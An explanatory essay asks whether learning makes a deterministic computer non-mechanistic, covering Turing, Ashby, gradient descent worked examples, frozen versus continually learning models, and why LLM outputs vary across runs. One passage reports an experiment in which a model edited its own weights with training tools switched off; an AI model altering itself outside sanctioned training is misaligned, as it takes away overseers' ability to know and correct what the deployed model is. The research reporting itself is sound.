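# Does learning make a deterministic computer non-mechanistic?

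## What do "deterministic", "mechanistic" and "learning" mean?

A digital computer is a machine that follows fixed rules. Its processor can carry out a small set of operations, such as adding two numbers or copying a number from one place in memory to another, and it always carries them out the same way. For most of the history of computing, a programmer also wrote step-by-step instructions for using those operations. For example, a payroll program deducts the right tax because someone typed in the tax bands.

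In machine learning, the programmer writes a procedure for getting better at a task and supplies examples. The machine ends up with behaviour that nobody wrote and that its makers often can't explain, though the hardware is still doing arithmetic. Some people conclude that a computer which changes its own behaviour is no longer a mere mechanism. Others reply that it has only done more arithmetic. They disagree partly because "mechanistic" has at least three meanings, so the two sides can argue without contradicting each other.

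### Determined, predictable, explicable

A computer is deterministic if the same complete starting state and the same inputs always give the same outputs. "State" means everything stored in the machine that affects what it does next: the program, the data and, if the program uses random numbers, the seed from which it computes them. The state must be complete because a deterministic program can look random if the seed is left out. For example, a card game on a phone deals a different hand every time, typically because it takes a fresh seed from somewhere such as the clock, but it would deal the same hand again from the same seed.

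Philosophers apply the same idea to the whole world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Carl Hoefer defines determinism roughly as the view that the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. The French mathematician Laplace famously illustrated this by imagining an intelligence that knew every force and position in the universe and could calculate the whole future from them. His illustration is misleading because it makes determinism sound like a claim about what somebody could predict, which is how Karl Popper defined it. Hoefer thinks that, for humans and other finite agents, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all". In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until any forecast is useless, even if the system obeys its laws exactly. And we can forecast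 that a million tosses of a fair coin will come out close to half heads without assuming determinism.

Measurement is less of an obstacle to prediction with a computer, since an engineer can in principle copy every bit of its state. The difficulty is the amount of computation needed. The ten-millionth prime number is already determined, but most people who want to know it need a computer to calculate it. For many programs, predicting the output just means running a second copy.

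Explicability, which also differs from these, means that someone can say why the output came out as it did. A sailor can forecast a storm from a barometer without knowing what causes storms, and someone who understands how a die tumbles still can't predict the number. Hoefer links determinism historically to Leibniz's principle that everything has a sufficient reason, but notes that determinism is a weaker claim. A complete deterministic history accounts for later states by earlier states and laws, but there may be no explanation of why the earliest state was the way it was.

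Even when every number in a trained neural network is visible, it can be hard to tell what the network is for. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* gives -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191 as examples of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A specialist who knew they were weights would still struggle to work out the model's purpose. The difficulty may also depend on who is looking. The same article reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology claim GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, worked out from the weights alone that someone had trained a second model to play the video game Pong. The models in those tests were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher outside the project, thinks Astra probably succeeded only because its training had included earlier experiments of the same kind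 by humans.

### Three senses of "mechanistic"

In the **causal** sense, a system is mechanistic if everything it does follows from physical parts acting by fixed rules, with or without chance events. A lottery drum is mechanistic in this sense because the number drawn depends only on the balls, a stream of air and a chute. The definition allows for chance because otherwise a single truly random event inside a chip would make a computer non-mechanistic, and hardly anyone who worries about learning machines has that in mind.

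In the **explanatory** sense, a system is mechanistic if someone can explain its behaviour by identifying its parts, what each one does and how they are organised. For example, anyone who takes the lid off a toilet cistern can soon see how it works. The handle lifts a valve, the water leaves, the float sinks and opens the inlet, the tank refills, and the rising float shuts the inlet again.

In the **rote** sense, a system is mechanistic if it only carries out behaviour that someone specified in advance. A music box, for example, plays only the tune on its cylinder. People mean something like this when they complain that a clerk answered them "mechanically".

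The music box is mechanistic in all three senses, which is perhaps why it's easy to think there is only one. The lottery drum is mechanistic in the causal sense but not the rote sense, because its numbers aren't specified in advance. If a child memorises a poem in a language she doesn't speak, her recital is rote. But no neuroscientist could explain which parts of her brain hold the poem and how one line brings on the next, so for now the recital isn't mechanistic in the explanatory sense. A failure in the explanatory sense might reflect something about the system, or only the current state of the science.

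Alan Turing used the rote sense in describing computation. *Was Turing a (Computational) Mechanist?* (Stacewicz, Kubiak and Greif, 2024) recounts that in 1936 he modelled computation on a human clerk calculating with pencil and paper. His imaginary machine reads one symbol at a time from a tape and follows rules of a single form: if you are in state *p* and reading symbol *x*, write *y*, move one cell left or right, and go into state *q*. In 1948 he wrote that such machines can do anything people would describe as "rule of thumb" or "purely mechanical".

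Turing's phrase is about the steps, though. A clerk can follow every rule and still arrive at a number that surprises the person who wrote the rules. The rote sense is stronger because it requires that someone specified the behaviour itself, not just the steps that led to it. It's very easy to confuse "it only follows its instructions" in Turing's sense with "it only does what someone had in mind", and people don't notice the difference with a payroll program because both descriptions fit it.

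### What philosophers count as a mechanism

The explanatory sense has the most developed theory of the three. Its older tradition goes back to the seventeenth century, when Descartes described the visible universe "as if it were a machine" and considered only the shapes and movements of its parts. Stacewicz and colleagues list eight features of this classical mechanism, which they treat as family resemblances. Only one is necessary, that the phenomena are effects of activities and interactions between the parts of a compound system. The other features include deterministic operation and a stable structure, "possibly even unchangeable". Much of the intuition that a machine stops being mechanistic when it changes itself through experience probably comes from this classical picture.

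*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), the standard modern starting point, defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things, and activities are what those things do. In the paper's example of one nerve cell signalling to another, the first cell releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. On this account, describing this process explains how the signal gets across.

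They require a complete description of a mechanism to be continuous. If a mechanism runs from A to B to C, the arrows between the stages explain how A leads to C, so each arrow has to stand for a definite activity such as binding or diffusing. If nobody can say what an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap, even if C reliably follows A. A mechanism also depends on how its parts are organised. A cistern won't flush if its parts are rearranged, whereas shaking a sack of rice doesn't change its weight, which is just the sum of the weights of the grains.

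Machamer and colleagues warned readers not to think only of things that push and pull, and they limited their claims to molecular biology and neurobiology, leaving other fields open. Later philosophers loosened the definition further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes a "minimal" version, which Stuart Glennan and others proposed and philosophers in the field have broadly adopted. In this version, a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are "organized so as to be responsible for the phenomenon". The definition omits the word "regular" so that it includes mechanisms that work only once or only occasionally. The parts may behave randomly, and they may be scattered through the system without a distinct location for each job. A mechanism also doesn't need a designer, which is one way it differs from a machine.

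Critics cited in the same entry complain that such a loose definition excludes almost nothing. That seems too harsh, since it excludes bare correlations and objects that aren't doing anything. Still, the definition is easy to meet, and a system might meet it even though nobody has yet found the parts that explain its behavior.

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as the study of a network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms that humans can understand. They distinguish explaining why a system gave a particular output from explaining how it works inside, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. They cite the researcher Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program that survives only as machine code. Williams, Oldenburg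 and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field's ultimate goal is what philosophers call a mechanistic explanation. They add that the obvious components of a network often don't correspond to meaningful functions, and that what should count as a part is disputed.

### Neural networks, training and inference

The obvious components are very simple. A neural network takes in a list of numbers, which might be the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and puts out another list, which might be a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". In between sit units called neurons. The name comes from biology, but each one is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies every number coming in by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple rule that bends it. A common choice of rule is to replace any negative total with zero:

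output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights, and *b* is a constant that training adjusts along with them.

Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 2 and 3, its weights are 0.5 and −0.2, and *b* is zero. The sum is 1.0 − 0.6, so the neuron outputs 0.4. If the second weight is −0.5 instead, the sum is −0.5, which the rule turns into zero. Changing one stored number changes the output from 0.4 to zero, even though the inputs and the arithmetic stay the same.

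Neurons come in layers. The first layer works on the input, and each later layer works on the outputs of the one before it. The whole design depends on the bending rule (a "nonlinearity"). Without it, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums, which can't capture a pattern as simple as "one or the other but not both".

People don't ordinarily pick a network's weights by hand. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains that the weights start out random and training gradually adjusts them until the network does something useful. Frank Denneman's *The Misconception of Self-Learning Capabilities of Large Language Models During Production* (2024) divides training into stages. In the forward pass, the network computes an output for an example. The training program then measures how far off that output was, which is called the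 loss, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and goes on to more examples.

For example, if the neuron above gives 0.4 when the right answer is 1, the gap is 0.6. If the loss is the square of the gap, it is 0.36. Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the neuron give 0.6 and lowers the loss to 0.16, so the training program raises that weight. In a real network, the program uses calculus to find which direction of change in all the weights lowers the loss, then changes them slightly in that direction. Some training raises a reward instead of reducing an error, but it also works by changing the weights. A programmer chose the loss and the rule for changing the weights, and that rule stays fixed as the weights change.

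Inference is the use of a trained network. It consists of forward passes, usually with the weights unchanged. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life cycle of a large language model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers do release updated versions, but the model isn't learning from users as they talk to it. When a chatbot recalls a user's name from an earlier conversation, the software has typically saved a note and added it to the text the model receives.

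Whether that counts as learning depends on how broadly the word is used. The article in Transformer uses it only for changes to the weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field now largely treats continual learning, meaning learning that continues after release, as managing the text a model has in front of it. A saved note does change the machine's state, since it affects what the machine does next. But people doubt whether a computer is still a mechanism when the weights themselves change, which is "learning" in the narrow sense.

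Developers choose to freeze a model's weights, and some researchers are working to end the practice. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method from Google Research that gives a language model a scheduled "sleep" phase, when it moves what it learned in use into its long-term weights. The method is not yet a product. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, with the training tools switched off. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication. It also quotes Turing, who said in 1947 that letting a machine alter its own instructions provides a mechanism for learning,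 "but this of course does not get us very far".

### Which sense is at stake

The question of what changes in a fixed machine when it learns concerns the causal sense of "mechanistic". The question of whether real neural networks are deterministic partly concerns that sense too, but a network could be nondeterministic and still be mechanistic in the causal sense, which allows for chance.

The explanatory sense applies to the most questions. These include why a network is hard to explain when every step is known, how much learned behaviour researchers have explained in terms of parts, and whether a network without one correct set of parts is still a mechanism. Another is whether explanations by goals or by training compete with mechanistic explanations or are compatible with them.

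People use the rote sense when they ask whether a learning machine does only what it was told. The question of whether learning makes a deterministic computer non-mechanistic needs a separate answer for each of the three senses, because the answers may differ.

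## What changes in a fixed machine when it learns?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing noticed that a learning machine can seem contradictory. A machine's rules should describe completely how it will react, whatever has happened to it before. They therefore already cover every possible lesson, so no lesson can change them. Yet a machine that learns seems to end up with different rules. The puzzle concerns the causal sense of "mechanistic", which requires the parts to act by fixed rules.

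Turing agreed that the rules of operation never change, but he thought learning changes some lesser rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably meaning that Congress keeps passing and repealing laws while the procedure for passing them stays the same. The comparison is imperfect, because Americans can amend the Constitution, whereas no program can change how a processor adds.

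One of his own examples illustrates the two levels. He imagined a machine whose memory holds statements, some of them labelled as well established. The machine is built to carry out any command that gets this label. Suppose a teacher tells it, "Do your homework now", and the machine records that the teacher said so. If its memory also holds "Everything that teacher says is true", it can derive the command and label it as well established, and it then starts the homework. The command is a rule that the machine acquired and may later lose, but no lesson alters the built-in mechanism that turns labelled commands into actions.

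A digital computer can work like this because it stores its instructions in the same memory as its data, so a program can overwrite the instructions. The part that Turing called the control, which makes the machine carry out its instructions in the right order, is built into the hardware.

### Can a machine change its own rules?

Like Turing, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worried about this. He was an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, Ashby (1947) reported that people "widely denied" that a machine could be determinate and still reorganise itself. He thought the question mattered for the theory of the nervous system, because there was much evidence that this system is determinate and reorganises itself.

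By 1962 Ashby had argued that, strictly speaking, nothing reorganises itself. Cosma Shalizi summarises the argument in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Ashby used "organization" to mean the rule that takes a system's present state to its next one. If this rule seems to change as the state changes, we have described it badly. The real rule is longer, of the form "in this state do one thing, in that state do another", and it stays the same throughout. If instead something outside the system changes the rule, the system isn't reorganising *itself*, and if we count the outside thing as part of the system, we again have a single fixed rule.

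Ashby applied this to improvement as well. *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes him on changing from a bad way of behaving to a good one: "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense." He thought a machine could appear to do this only when coupled to something else. For a learning machine, that could be a teacher or a file of examples.

The argument also covers a program that rewrites its own learning procedure. If the procedure is stored in memory, it is part of the state, and the fixed rule is whatever the processor does with the contents of memory. But by the same reasoning, no person ever changes their ways, because the laws of physics stay the same. Shalizi himself doubts that Ashby's definition captures what most people mean by self-organisation. So the argument shows that we can't distinguish learning machines from mechanisms by saying that they change their own rules,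 but it leaves open what is distinctive about learning.

### A fixed rule and a changing state

Turing's simplest example of a machine is a wheel with three positions. It clicks round one position every second unless someone stops it with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. Two small tables describe the whole machine. One gives the next position for each combination of current position and lever setting, and the other gives whether the lamp is lit in each position.

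Every deterministic computer has a description of this kind, though the tables may be enormous. Write *s* for the complete state and *i* for the input. Let *U*(*s*, *i*) be the next state and *F*(*s*, *i*) the output. If the machine starts in state *s*₁ and receives the inputs *i*₁, *i*₂, *i*₃ and so on, then at each step *t*:

output: *o*ₜ = *F*(*s*ₜ, *i*ₜ)

next state: *s*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*s*ₜ, *i*ₜ)

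*U* and *F* never change. It follows that every output depends only on the starting state and the inputs so far, and the proof is a short induction. At the first step the state is *s*₁, so it depends on nothing else. Now suppose that at step *t* the state depends only on *s*₁ and the inputs before step *t*. The next state is *U*(*s*ₜ, *i*ₜ), which adds nothing except the input *i*ₜ. So the state at step *t* + 1 depends only on *s*₁ and the inputs before step *t* + 1. The claim therefore holds at every step. And since the output at step *t* is *F*(*s*ₜ, *i*ₜ), it depends only on *s*₁ and the inputs up to and including *i*ₜ. The third output, for example, is

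*o*₃ = *F*(*U*(*U*(*s*₁, *i*₁), *i*₂), *i*₃)

"The rule the machine follows" can mean its current response, which takes the present input to the present output and can change whenever the machine's state changes. It can also mean the map from the starting state and the whole series of inputs to the output, which never changes. Turing's paradox comes from using the same phrase for both. A lesson changes the current response in the way the fixed map already specified.

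Nothing in the proof is specific to learning, so it applies equally to the wheel, and nobody thinks the wheel learns. A change of state seems to count as learning when it moves later responses towards some standard. Turing described a simple machine that does this with two signals. A punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat what it just did, and a reward signal makes it more likely to. Such a machine differs from the wheel in where *U* takes the state, but it still goes from one state to the next by a fixed rule.

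Chance makes little difference here. If a computer uses a physical source of randomness, we can count each random event as another input, and the same proof shows that the output depends on the starting state, the ordinary inputs and the random events. Turing recommended including a random element in a learning machine to help it search for good behaviour. He also noted that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has one, because a machine that based its choices on the digits of π would look much the same.

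### Two lessons in two orders

Consider a machine with a single weight, *w*. When someone gives it a number *x*, it answers *wx*. A lesson is a pair (*x*, *y*), where *y* is the right answer for *x*, and after each lesson the machine changes its weight by the rule

*w* ← *w* − 0.1(*wx* − *y*)*x*

The term in brackets is the error, the machine's answer minus the right one. Multiplying it by *x* gives the slope of half the squared error, or how fast it rises as *w* rises. The machine moves *w* a small step in the opposite direction, and the 0.1 controls the step's size.

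Suppose *w* starts at 0 and there are two lessons, (1, 2) and (2, 2).

| Order of lessons | *w* after the first | *w* after the second | Answer to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) then (2, 2) | 0 − 0.1(0 − 2)1 = 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.1(0.4 − 2)2 = 0.52 | 1.56 |
| (2, 2) then (1, 2) | 0 − 0.1(0 − 2)2 = 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.1(0.4 − 2)1 = 0.56 | 1.68 |

The order matters because the size of the second correction depends on the weight left by the first lesson. The lesson (1, 2) changes any weight *w* to 0.9*w* + 0.2, and the lesson (2, 2) changes it to 0.6*w* + 0.4. If the starting weight is *w*, giving (1, 2) first produces 0.54*w* + 0.52, and giving (2, 2) first produces 0.54*w* + 0.56. So when (1, 2) comes first, the answer to 3 is always 1.62*w* + 1.56. This formula is a small part of the map from histories to outputs, and it was true before the machine had any lessons.

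The starting weight and the lessons fix both answers completely, but no programmer chose 1.56 or 1.68. The programmer chose the form *wx*, the number 0.1 and the starting weight. *Computers and Automata* contains an early discussion of a similar situation, in which the writer of a simple learning program programs the machine's action only "at one remove". An operator couldn't teach that machine to print different figures after alternate stimuli, because the programmer hadn't allowed for it. The one-weight machine has a similar limit, which belongs to the constitution in Turing's comparison. Whatever lessons it gets, it will answer 0 to the input 0, because *w* times 0 is 0.

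Different histories can also lead to the same state. A single lesson of (1, 5.2) takes *w* from 0 to 0.52, and the machine then behaves exactly like the one that had the lessons (1, 2) and (2, 2). McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, found the same thing in networks of idealised nerve cells. The present state and the incoming signals determine the next state, but in general the previous state can't be worked out from the present one. They told psychiatrists that "for prognosis, history is never necessary", because the past affects the future only through the present state.

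### From one weight to billions

The same account works for a large neural network, but its state contains much more than one number.

The one-weight rule above extends to many weights. Each weight has its own slope, and the training program moves the weight slightly against that slope. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the one-weight rule is a complete example of it.

Training programs also usually handle examples in batches. If the one-weight machine adds up the corrections from both lessons before it changes *w*, the weight goes from 0 to 0.6 whichever lesson comes first. In exact arithmetic, then, the order within a batch doesn't affect the result, but the result still depends on which examples share a batch and which batch comes first. The program typically shuffles the examples into an order determined by a seed.

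The starting weights normally come from a seed as well. They are random because, if all the neurons in a layer started with identical weights, they would typically get identical corrections and stay copies of one another. The starting weights can affect the result long afterwards. In the one-weight machine, 54% of any difference in the starting weight remains after the two lessons.

Many training programs also keep a memory of recent corrections, so that a weight that has been moving in one direction tends to keep moving that way. Suppose a machine stores a running value *v* beside its weight *w*. At each lesson it replaces *v* with 0.9*v* plus the new slope, then subtracts 0.1*v* from *w*. Give two such machines, both with *w* = 0.5, the lesson (2, 1). Each already answers this correctly, so the slope is 0. If one machine starts with *v* = 0, its weight stays at 0.5. If the other starts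 with *v* = 1, its *v* becomes 0.9 and its weight drops to 0.41. The machines had the same weight and received the same lesson, but they learned different things from it because their state also included *v*.

So the complete state of a training run includes the weights, this optimiser memory, the random-number generator's current value, the training examples and the program's place in them. If the program makes smaller updates later in training, the state also includes a count of the steps so far. A run of a million steps applies the same *U* a million times. Repeating the run from the same complete state must give the same final weights, provided that the hardware rounds every calculation the same way each time, which real chips and servers don't always do. Two runs with different seeds can give different networks because their random-number generators start from different values.

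### Frozen weights and continued learning

Developers normally freeze a language model's weights before they release it, but its state still changes while people use it. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe this for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan, call tools such as a search engine, and act on what comes back. They write the process as

*S*ᵣ₊₁ = Update(*S*ᵣ, *Y*ᵣ, *A*ᵣ, *O*ᵣ)

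*S*ᵣ is the state at round *r*, which covers the user's goal, the conversation, any retrieved material, the available tools and the outside environment. *Y*ᵣ is the text the model generates, *A*ᵣ is the action the software reads from that text, and *O*ᵣ is the result of the action. For example, a customer-support agent might generate a request to look up an order, and the result would become part of the state for the next round.

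The model's output often involves random sampling. But as Hydari and Iqbal point out, it becomes a deterministic function once we fix the weights, the input text, the sampling procedure, the state of the random-number generator and the numerical environment. This is the function *F* again, with every part of the state listed.

So a frozen model and one that keeps learning both fit the same equations, but they differ in how much of the state *U* can alter. Using a frozen model changes the text and perhaps some saved notes. If someone deletes the notes and starts a new conversation with the same random seed, the model returns to its starting state. Using a model that keeps learning also changes its weights, and starting a new conversation doesn't undo those changes.

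In *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes wrote about conditioning in animals that "to each state of conditioning there corresponds a different automaton". An automaton is an abstract machine like Turing's wheel. If we freeze the one-weight machine at 0.52, it will always multiply by 0.52. Freezing it at 0.56 gives us a different machine. While it is learning, it passes through many such machines, and the learning rule determines which comes next.

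If the machine is frozen, a tester who enters 3 on Monday and gets 1.56 can rely on getting 1.56 again on Friday. If users are still giving it lessons, the machine is just as mechanistic in the causal sense, but Monday's test no longer shows how it will respond on Friday.

### Replacing a learner with a table

A machine with limited memory can only be in a limited number of states, so in principle someone could list every state in advance, write down what happens in each, and build a machine that just looks up the answers.

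Call the lesson (1, 2) A and the lesson (2, 2) B. Suppose that the one-weight machine takes at most two lessons and that the only question anyone asks it is "3". Then this table does everything it can do:

| Row | Lessons so far | Answer to 3 | If lesson A comes, go to | If lesson B comes, go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | row 2 | row 3 |
| 2 | A | 0.6 | row 4 | row 5 |
| 3 | B | 1.2 | row 6 | row 7 |
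| 4 | A, A | 1.14 | stop | stop |
| 5 | A, B | 1.56 | stop | stop |
| 6 | B, A | 1.68 | stop | stop |
| 7 | B, B | 1.92 | stop | stop |

A machine that follows this table needs a marker to show which row it is on. It has no weight or learning rule and does no arithmetic, yet it gives the same answers as the learner after any series of lessons. The method works for any learner with a fixed amount of memory. If the memory holds *N* bits, it has at most 2ᴺ states, so the table needs at most 2ᴺ rows, with columns for every possible input.

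We can reasonably say that the table machine learns, because its marker moves and its answers change with its lessons. But the table itself never changes, and the marker does the same job as the position of Turing's wheel. If such a machine can produce all of a learner's behaviour, that behaviour gives us no reason to think that learning involves a new kind of causation.

The two machines can still differ greatly in how hard they are to build. With two possible lessons and a limit of 20, the table needs a row for each of 2,097,151 histories. With a limit of 100, it needs about 2.5 × 10³⁰ rows, while the learning rule still fits on one line. Turing estimated that the computer at Manchester had about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states, which is roughly a 1 followed by 50,000 zeros. For a language model, even the inputs are too numerous to list. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens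 (words and word fragments) allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens.

It also doesn't show that the two machines work the same way inside, as McCulloch and Pitts recognised when they proved a similar result in 1943. In their model of learning, a connection between two nerve cells does nothing until both cells are active at once, and works permanently after that. They proved that a network with such connections has an equivalent whose wiring never changes. The equivalent network replaces each changeable connection with a loop of cells. When the two original cells are active together, they start a signal that keeps going round the loop and serves as the memory.

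But McCulloch and Pitts wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They believed that learning in a real nervous system is a lasting physical change, because it can survive sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma. A signal going round a loop presumably wouldn't survive all of those. So the fixed network might give the right outputs without correctly describing how an animal learns.

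The same difference appears when we interfere with the one-weight machine and its table. If we raise the learner's weight from 0.52 to 0.62, every answer changes by 0.1 times the input, so the answer to 3 rises by 0.3 and the answer to 10 rises by 1, whereas if we alter one answer in the table, the others stay the same. The two machines behave identically when nobody interferes with them, but their parts do different jobs, so they need different explanations. Their equivalence therefore helps us decide whether the learner is mechanistic in the causal sense, but helps very little with the explanatory sense.

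### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

One argument against calling a learning machine mechanical is that nobody wrote rules for what it does. Turing discussed a very similar argument about people, that human beings can't be machines because nobody can write down what a person should do in every possible situation. We might have a rule to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but a fault may make both lights come on together. If we add a rule for that, some further difficulty may turn up later. Turing agreed that the rules can't all be written down, but he rejected the conclusion that human beings can't be machines.

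His version of the argument was roughly that if each person lived by a definite set of rules, people would be no better than machines, but there are no such rules, so people aren't machines. This is a logical mistake, like arguing that a cat isn't an animal because all dogs are animals and a cat isn't a dog.

Turing suspected that people miss the mistake because they confuse "rules of conduct" with "laws of behaviour". A rule of conduct is a precept that someone can be aware of and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature as it applies to a body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The argument's logic becomes sound if we replace rules of conduct with laws of behaviour, because Turing thought that anything subject to such laws is a machine of some sort, and vice versa. But the argument then needs the premise that no complete laws of behaviour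 exist, and he could think of no circumstances in which anyone could say they had searched enough to know that.

Turing backed this up with a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage, and when given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict what it would say to a number they hadn't tried. The program was a complete law for those replies, but an outsider could study them for a very long time and conclude that no such law existed.

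With a learning machine we are better placed than that outsider, because we have the laws, which are *U* and *F*, together with the state. Nobody wrote a rule of conduct for the one-weight machine to answer 1.56 to 3, or considered what it should do with −7. It still answers −3.64 if its weight is 0.52, because *F* gives an output for every possible input. The same is true of a neural network that drives a car. Perhaps nobody thought about a traffic light showing red and green together, and no such case came up in training. The arithmetic will still produce outputs for steering and braking, though they may be wrong.

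It may be true that nobody wrote rules for a learning machine's behaviour, but that doesn't show that the machine is non-mechanistic in the causal sense. It shows only that the machine isn't mechanistic in the rote sense, which is true even of the machine with one weight and two lessons.

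## Are real neural networks deterministic?

A chatbot asked the same question twice usually gives two different answers. A deterministic machine gives the same output whenever it has the same starting state and the same inputs, so either the state or the inputs differed between the two runs, or the machine involves real chance. Even with real chance, the machine could still be mechanistic in the causal sense, which requires fixed rules but allows chance.

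Hydari and Iqbal sort the causes of variation into layers. The innermost layer is the choice of each word. The outer layers are the chips and servers that do the arithmetic, the text the software assembles for the model, and the databases and websites an AI agent consults.

### Sampling the next word

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks a token.

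In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, a customer-support agent can look up the order (probability 0.637), escalate the case (0.202), ask a question (0.142) or refuse the request (0.019). A pseudo-random generator computes a number between 0 and 1 from a seed and passes it to the decoder. The agent looks up the order if the number is below 0.637, escalates the case if it is between 0.637 and 0.839, and so on. The same number always leads to the same choice.

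Hydari and Iqbal describe this step with two formulas. Leaving out the symbols for the weights and the decoder's settings, they are:

*Y*ᵣ ~ *D*(*P*(· | *S*ᵣ))

*Y*ᵣ = *D*(*P*(· | *S*ᵣ), *R*ᵣ)

As before, *Y*ᵣ is the generated text and *S*ᵣ is the agent's state at round *r*. *P* gives the probabilities that the model computes from that state, and *D* is the decoder. The sign ~ means "is a random draw from". In the second formula, *R*ᵣ is the state of the pseudo-random generator, and including it makes the text a function of the inputs. Both formulas describe the same machine, and the second is useful if we know the generator's state, the first if we don't.

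Users can often turn sampling off with a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the decoder favours high-scoring tokens. When the temperature is lowered from 1 to 0.5, the chance that the agent looks up the order rises from 0.637 to 0.869. At zero, the decoder normally takes the token with the highest score, so it needs no random number. Even at zero, commercial services still give different answers to the same question.

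### Rounding and the order of addition

The remaining variation starts with how computers store numbers. They usually store numbers that aren't whole in floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. If a computer kept only three, it would round the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 from 1,253.4 to 1,250.

This makes the result of an addition depend on the order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, gives this example, where 1e20 means a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

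(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 is too small to affect the stored digits of 1e20, so it disappears. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1. The company also took eight numbers whose true sum is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders, which produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

Neural networks mostly compute long sums, because each neuron adds up its weighted inputs. The graphics chips (GPUs) that run most large models divide this work among many small processors called cores. According to a popular explanation, the cores finish in an unpredictable order, the chip adds their results in that order, and the rounding therefore varies from run to run.

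Some GPU operations can give different results when repeated on the same inputs, but a language model typically doesn't use any of them when it generates text. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large grids of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result each time. The chip makes rounding errors, but it makes the same ones each time it repeats the multiplication, so rounding alone can't explain why a model gives different answers to the same prompt.

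### Sharing a server with other people

A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes how the chip divides the work. When there are many requests, each core can do a whole sum for one request. When there are few, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split a single sum between several cores and combine their results.

Suppose a chip rounds every result to three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If a single core adds them in order, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. The same happens with each further 4, so the final answer is 1,000. If two cores split the job, one adds 1,000 and 4 and gets 1,000, while the other adds 4 and 4 and gets 8. The total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller, but even a tiny difference can change which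 of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

A request's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, although their words don't enter the calculation. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-42* that the differences come from how the chip adds up a token's own numbers, not from the values in the rest of the batch.

Such a server is deterministic if we count every request it receives as an input, because the same set of requests gives the same set of answers. Each user sees only their own request, so the server looks random to them.

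Thinking Machines tested this explanation by replacing the kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on the chip. Its new kernels are batch-invariant. They add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, so the request gets exactly the same numerical result.

The company first ran a large open model, Qwen3-235B, with ordinary kernels. It gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The completions first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

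This is good evidence that the variation came from the arithmetic, because the company changed only how the chip did the arithmetic, and all the variation disappeared. If the model had contained another source of chance, it would probably have shown up in a million tokens. The test used a single prompt, about Feynman, but the explanation doesn't depend on the prompt's subject.

The batch-invariant kernels are slower. In a speed test on a much smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, ordinary software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42 seconds. The company had made little effort to optimise the kernels.

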